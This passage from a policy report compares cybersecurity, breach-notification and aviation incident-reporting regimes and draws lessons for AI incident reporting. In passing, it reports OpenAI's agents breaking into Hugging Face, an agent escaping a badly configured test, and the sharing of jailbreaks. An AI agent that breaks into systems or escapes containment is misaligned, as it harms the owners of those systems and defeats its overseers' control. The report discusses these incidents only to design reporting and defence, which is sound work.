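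The Act's future also affects AI. The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, in which companies and government agencies jointly find and repair software vulnerabilities as AI systems become better at exploiting them. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a letter from industry associations warning that the programme depends on the Act's protections. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but they attributed this warning to the administration.

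### What auditors found in the federal programme

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes technical signs of attacks and ways to block them between computers. The figures below come from a 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

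| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined in March. That company supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one reserved for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 2.3 million items at most.

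Legal protection and a free service were therefore not enough to keep participants. The auditors partly blame CISA for doing too little to recruit them. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

The evidence on usefulness is thin. The auditors asked 135 participants for their opinions and ten replied, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found the service useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to reply. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The joint report by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and other departments is more favourable, concluding that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies used what they received appropriately. But it mainly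 checks whether agencies complied with the Act, which they could do without preventing many attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum could have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one developer's decision to contribute or withdraw could account for most of the change in the number of jailbreaks shared.

### Laws that require companies to notify customers

Breach-notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. By 2015, 47 US states had such a law. The states passed their laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that already had a law with those that did not.

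Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, studied the effect of state disclosure laws using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After accounting for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

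This study is some of the best evidence that a disclosure duty reduces harm, because it measures harm to people instead of the number of reports. But the effect is modest, and an earlier version with fewer years of data found no statistically significant effect. Complaint data also omit victims who never complain, so if the laws encouraged more people to recognise and report identity theft, the study would understate the benefit.

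The 6.1 per cent reduction in theft is also little evidence of learning between competitors. Customers who receive a notice can watch their accounts, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send one. Both could reduce theft even if no other company learned anything. The Congressional Research Service found that outside experts, not the companies themselves, released most of the details about recent breaches. It also reports an industry complaint that a public notice can alert attackers.

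Unlike breach notifications, reports under California's AI law are confidential, so customers cannot use them to protect themselves and the developer does not face the same public pressure. The 6.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI incident law would achieve.

### The delayed rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its main requirement is still not in force. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, only federal civilian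 agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. They would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would also have to preserve related records, which the state AI laws do not require for any minimum period. Many commenters wanted the proposal to cover fewer organisations and impose less work.

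Unlike the state AI laws, the 2022 Act requires CISA to check whether each reported incident is part of a continuing threat and, where it can, quickly send anonymised warnings and defensive measures to others at risk. Competitors could thus benefit from a compulsory report without seeing it. The Act also limits the use of reports in lawsuits and enforcement, so companies have less reason to keep reports as short as possible.

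It is uncertain whether CISA could keep up with the reports. If each covered organisation reported one incident every ten years, the agency would receive more than 31,000 reports a year. A form it introduced in November 2026 should help, because victims use it to describe attackers' methods in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue. Analysts can more easily connect two attacks described in the same words.

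Large AI developers may fall under the rule, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors. The rule would then cover some incidents that the state AI laws miss. For instance, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's agents if the rule had been in force and Hugging Face had met its criteria. A jailbreak that only produced dangerous instructions would not count, because nobody would have broken into a computer system.

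### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who receives the data | Protection for the reporter | Who analyses | What competitors can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accident reports | NTSB | Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions in damages suits | NTSB, with the companies involved | Published causes and recommendations |
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA | No names; limited relief from FAA penalties | NASA's aviation experts | Alerts and a public database |
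| Pooled airline data | MITRE | Anonymity; no FAA penalties based on the pool | MITRE | Industry averages and study results |
| Cybersecurity sharing centres | The centre | Members' rules and the 2015 Act | The centre's staff | Warnings, sometimes depending on the fee |
| Federal indicator programme | CISA and participants | The 2015 Act | Mostly the recipients | Technical signs of attacks |
| Breach-notification laws | Customers and often state officials | Little | No designated body | Usually only the fact of a breach |
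| Critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | CISA | Limits on use in lawsuits and enforcement | CISA | Anonymised warnings |

In aviation, specialists turn most of the data into findings before other airlines see it. Even an airline with a small safety department can use the result, such as a notice about a confusing runway sign. The federal cybersecurity programme leaves more of the analysis to recipients, who may receive millions of indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses, with little explanation. A small bank may not be able to use a list of a million addresses.

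In aviation, different events are also reported to different bodies. The law requires crashes to be reported to the NTSB, while pilots can report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, so the duty to report accidents need not deter people from reporting near misses. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for keeping near misses in a voluntary channel. Unlike aviation's, however, the Forum's channel has no government agency that reads the reports and no database that anyone can search.

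### Where AI differs

Airlines often fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so a fault that one airline finds usually matters to its competitors. AI developers, by contrast, build their own models, and experiments have found that data from one model protects some models much better than others. Developers also use some of the same tests and software, such as Irregular's tests and the software that OpenAI's agents attacked, and reports about these would transfer more easily.

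Businesses that use AI models are more like the airlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that three developers supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments. If a hospital reported that a model had invented a drug dose, the report could warn every other hospital using that model. It would also reach the developer, which could fix the model for all of them.

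A second difference is the strength of the regulator. The FAA licenses pilots and can ground aircraft, so a promise to waive a penalty gives pilots a strong reason to report. California's fines are so small for a large AI developer that waiving them would hardly persuade it to reveal an embarrassing accident. The FAA can also turn a warning into an order, although the 2025 collision shows that it does not always do so.

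The comparison with aviation is also weaker for jailbreaks, because publishing one helps criminals as well as developers. NASA can therefore publish far more than a body that collects jailbreaks. Cybersecurity, where groups with closed membership share quick technical warnings, is a better guide for jailbreaks. An agent that escapes from a badly configured test is more like an aviation incident, because no outsider caused it and other developers can check for the same fault once they know about it. Publishing a report of the escape may still be risky if it names an unrepaired software flaw.

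Trout and colleagues borrow from both industries. They propose a voluntary, anonymised incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on NASA's system. They also propose a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act to make an AI sharing centre possible, and they want companies to be required to disclose severe incidents publicly, as US securities rules already require for cyberattacks. Several of the contributors work for insurers, which need this kind of data to set prices.

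AI developers might trust NIST with their reports as pilots trust NASA, because NIST does not punish companies. But pilots also report because the FAA will waive a penalty if they do. No US agency has comparable power over AI developers, so NIST could not offer them an equivalent incentive.
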